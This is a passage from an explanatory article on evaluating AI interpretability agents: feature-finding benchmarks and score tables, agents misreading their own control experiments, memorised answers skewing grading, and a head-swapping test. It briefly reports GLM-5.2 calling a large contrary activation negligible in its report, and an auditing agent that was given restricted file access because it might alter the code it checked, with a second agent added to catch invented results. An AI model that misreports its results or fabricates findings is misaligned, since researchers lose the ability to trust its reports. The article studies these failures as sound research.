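Here r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by activation on each of the eight concept texts, and r_exp is the same for the expert feature. Matching the expert feature gives a score of 100. A feature that is inactive on a text is ranked last for that text, which lowers its score severely. For Portuguese, the expert feature's average position is 13. Being inactive on one of the eight texts adds 16,384 to a submitted feature's average, which cuts its score to less than 0.2 however well it does on the other seven.

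The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates the concept from the controls:

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2·AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control does, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0.

For the steering score, the researchers steer the model with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary instructions. A judge model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4:

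Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

T_f is the average rating with the feature added, T_base is the rating without steering, and T_random is the rating with a random direction of the same length.

The table gives the average of three runs for each agent. The overall score is the plain average of the other three.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
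| Expert features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
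| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best selectivity score, 92.91, means the feature ranked a concept text above a control about 96% of the time. The top three overall scores are too close to rank, since they typically varied by up to two points between runs.

The expert's 98.92 is somewhat inflated because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to select the expert features. The agents may therefore be even closer to the expert on selectivity than the table shows.

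### Why steering lagged behind

The best steering score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the expert features. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble finding features that control the model's output. That is true of the features the agents submitted, but the agents had little chance to do better because their tool reported activations and ranks and did not let them steer. They had to guess a feature's effect on the output from the inputs that activate it, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had already found that few features score high on both input and output measures.

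Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much a steering test might help. Grok 4.6 chose the same feature in all three runs on only 35% of tasks. If we take its best steering result on each task, its average rises from 31.47 to 46.00. This overstates the gain because it uses the final scores to choose the best runs, but it shows that the agent often found a better feature than the one it submitted in a typical run. The lack of a steering test can't be the only reason the expert features steered better, though, because most of them also seem to have been selected based on activations.

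Agents can also choose features that score higher than the expert features. On the real-estate task, the expert feature's steering score was about 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. However, the scoring formula does not account for how often a feature makes the model's answers incoherent or badly repetitive. This happened 32.5% of the time with the feature that scored 90 and 52.5% of the time with the one that scored 94.

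### A good control, and a misread one

Claude Opus 5 used controls well in one search for a "cat" feature. It found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on a text about a cat sleeping on a windowsill, then wrote texts that contained the letters "cat" but were not about cats. The candidate's activation was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The expert feature's activations on the same three texts were 30.96, 1.27 and 0. Opus 5 rejected the candidate and submitted the expert feature.

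Another result in Tan and colleagues' paper casts doubt on their claim that the rejected feature detects the letters "cat". Kimi K3, searching the same layer for a Portuguese feature, rejected a candidate with the same number, 19127. Its activation was 35.33 on an English text about a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation, neither of which contains "cat". If both agents were measuring the same feature, it responds to a lot of ordinary text. Opus 5 was still right to reject it, but finding out why would have required a control without the letters "cat".

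In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 again wrote sound controls. It took a short text about going to a bakery and wrote it in Portuguese, Spanish and English, so that only the language changed. The feature it went on to submit had these activations, shown next to Kimi K3's results from a similar test about a market:

| Text | Feature chosen by Claude Opus 5 | Feature chosen by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 3.81 | 26.33 |
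| Spanish | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| English | 4.50 | 0.00 |

Opus 5's feature was more active on the English text than on the Portuguese one, which should have ruled it out. It was inactive on two of the eight Portuguese evaluation sentences, and it scored 41.7 for selectivity and 0 for steering. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 submitted the same feature in that run. Kimi K3 had found the expert feature, which makes the model introduce itself in Portuguese when asked in English.

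GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. As a control, it wrote a patient history that mentions no symptoms, but the feature it had chosen had an activation of 70.25 on that text. In its report, the agent dismissed this activation as negligible. When the researchers steered the model with the feature, it responded to a request to introduce itself by giving the medical history of a 32-year-old man.

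Tan and colleagues write that agents frequently misinterpret their measurements, but they mostly cite individual cases, so the error rate is unclear. More testing did not reliably prevent mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per task and came seventh, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. A simple safeguard would be to have the program, not the agent, reject any feature that responds more to a control than to the target.

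Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores are not the limit of what agents can do now, but it's hard to say how much higher the newer models would score. Four of the tested agents had comparable results on a general index of model ability, which ranked them in nearly the same order as the overall score did (a rank correlation of 0.8). With only four agents, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance one time in six. The index's correlation with the steering scores was only 0.4.

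### Grading agents against published research

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent can reproduce what human experts found, using six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. One circuit is a group of attention heads that completes "John gave a book to" with "Mary". The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit's components and had to work out what each one does. It could read attention patterns, patch activations and convert a head's output into next-token probabilities. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

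Over three runs of each analysis, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. For comparison, the researchers had the same model write its descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of results. Overall, the agent did no better. Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this comparison as evidence that designing experiments adds nothing.

Their first warning is that the published answers may be wrong or incomplete, so an agent can lose points for a correct answer. One paper had described a head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may behave this way more often on the task in the original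 paper, but the label is too strong as a general description.

Another circuit remembers which object is in which box. According to the original paper, 40 of its heads fetch the correct object, but this shared label hides differences between them. In 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, and another did so 2% of the time.

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. In the John-and-Mary task, the agent tried verbs unrelated to giving and replaced the people with companies to test whether its description still held. The single-pass method can't run such tests, but it gets the same score if its description matches. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks the process by rerunning the code behind interpretability studies. The researchers had to restrict its access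 to files because it might alter the code it was checking, and they added another agent to catch invented results.

### Answers the model already knew

The third warning is that the model may have read the papers. Without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads in the John-and-Mary circuit and say what each type does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of it. Claude's recall was easy to miss because, during the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the research but guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

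Memory could also explain why the agent and the single pass scored about the same, since experiments add little when the model has memorized the answer or can guess it.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The scores of both methods fell substantially once α passed 0.7. If Claude were only reciting the paper, its score would have stayed high even at α = 1, where none of the real data is left, so memory can't explain everything. Below 0.7, the scores hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory of the paper or that it was reading noisy data well. For example, if a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name, this falls to about 0.32 at α = 0.6, and the shuffled copy adds a false peak of about 0.48 somewhere else. If the false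 peak lands in a different place in each prompt, a model can still find the real pattern by comparing prompts.

A better remedy is to use circuits that no paper has described. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. These programs show what each of the 163 components does. The best agent assigned components to one of five roles with 79% accuracy, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best average score for descriptions of individual components was 0.59 out of 1.

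The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted the observations, and most failures came later, when the agent had to test them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Khan and colleagues also list incomplete test plans and unresolved hypotheses among the failures. These results and the Portuguese case suggest that agents are better at proposing explanations than at checking them. However, these circuits average only two components, so they are much simpler than those in the published analyses.

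### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

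distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the next-token probabilities change after the exchange, and it is zero if they stay the same.

They then use these distances to score the agent's groups. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

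| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated methods beat random grouping but usually fell short of the published groups. Individual runs varied a lot, and the best run on acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. A researcher could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent result. But this score agreed unevenly with the published groups, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 and only 0.03 for the one in Pythia.

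The test checks which heads an agent groups together, not what it says they do, so an agent that swapped the descriptions of two correct groups would get the same score. A grouping that the model remembered from a paper would also score well. Two heads with different functions may seem interchangeable because they hardly affect the answer or because other heads compensate. But two heads with the same function in different layers may look different, because each receives inputs that the other's weights were not trained to handle. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it does not solve all the problems they found.
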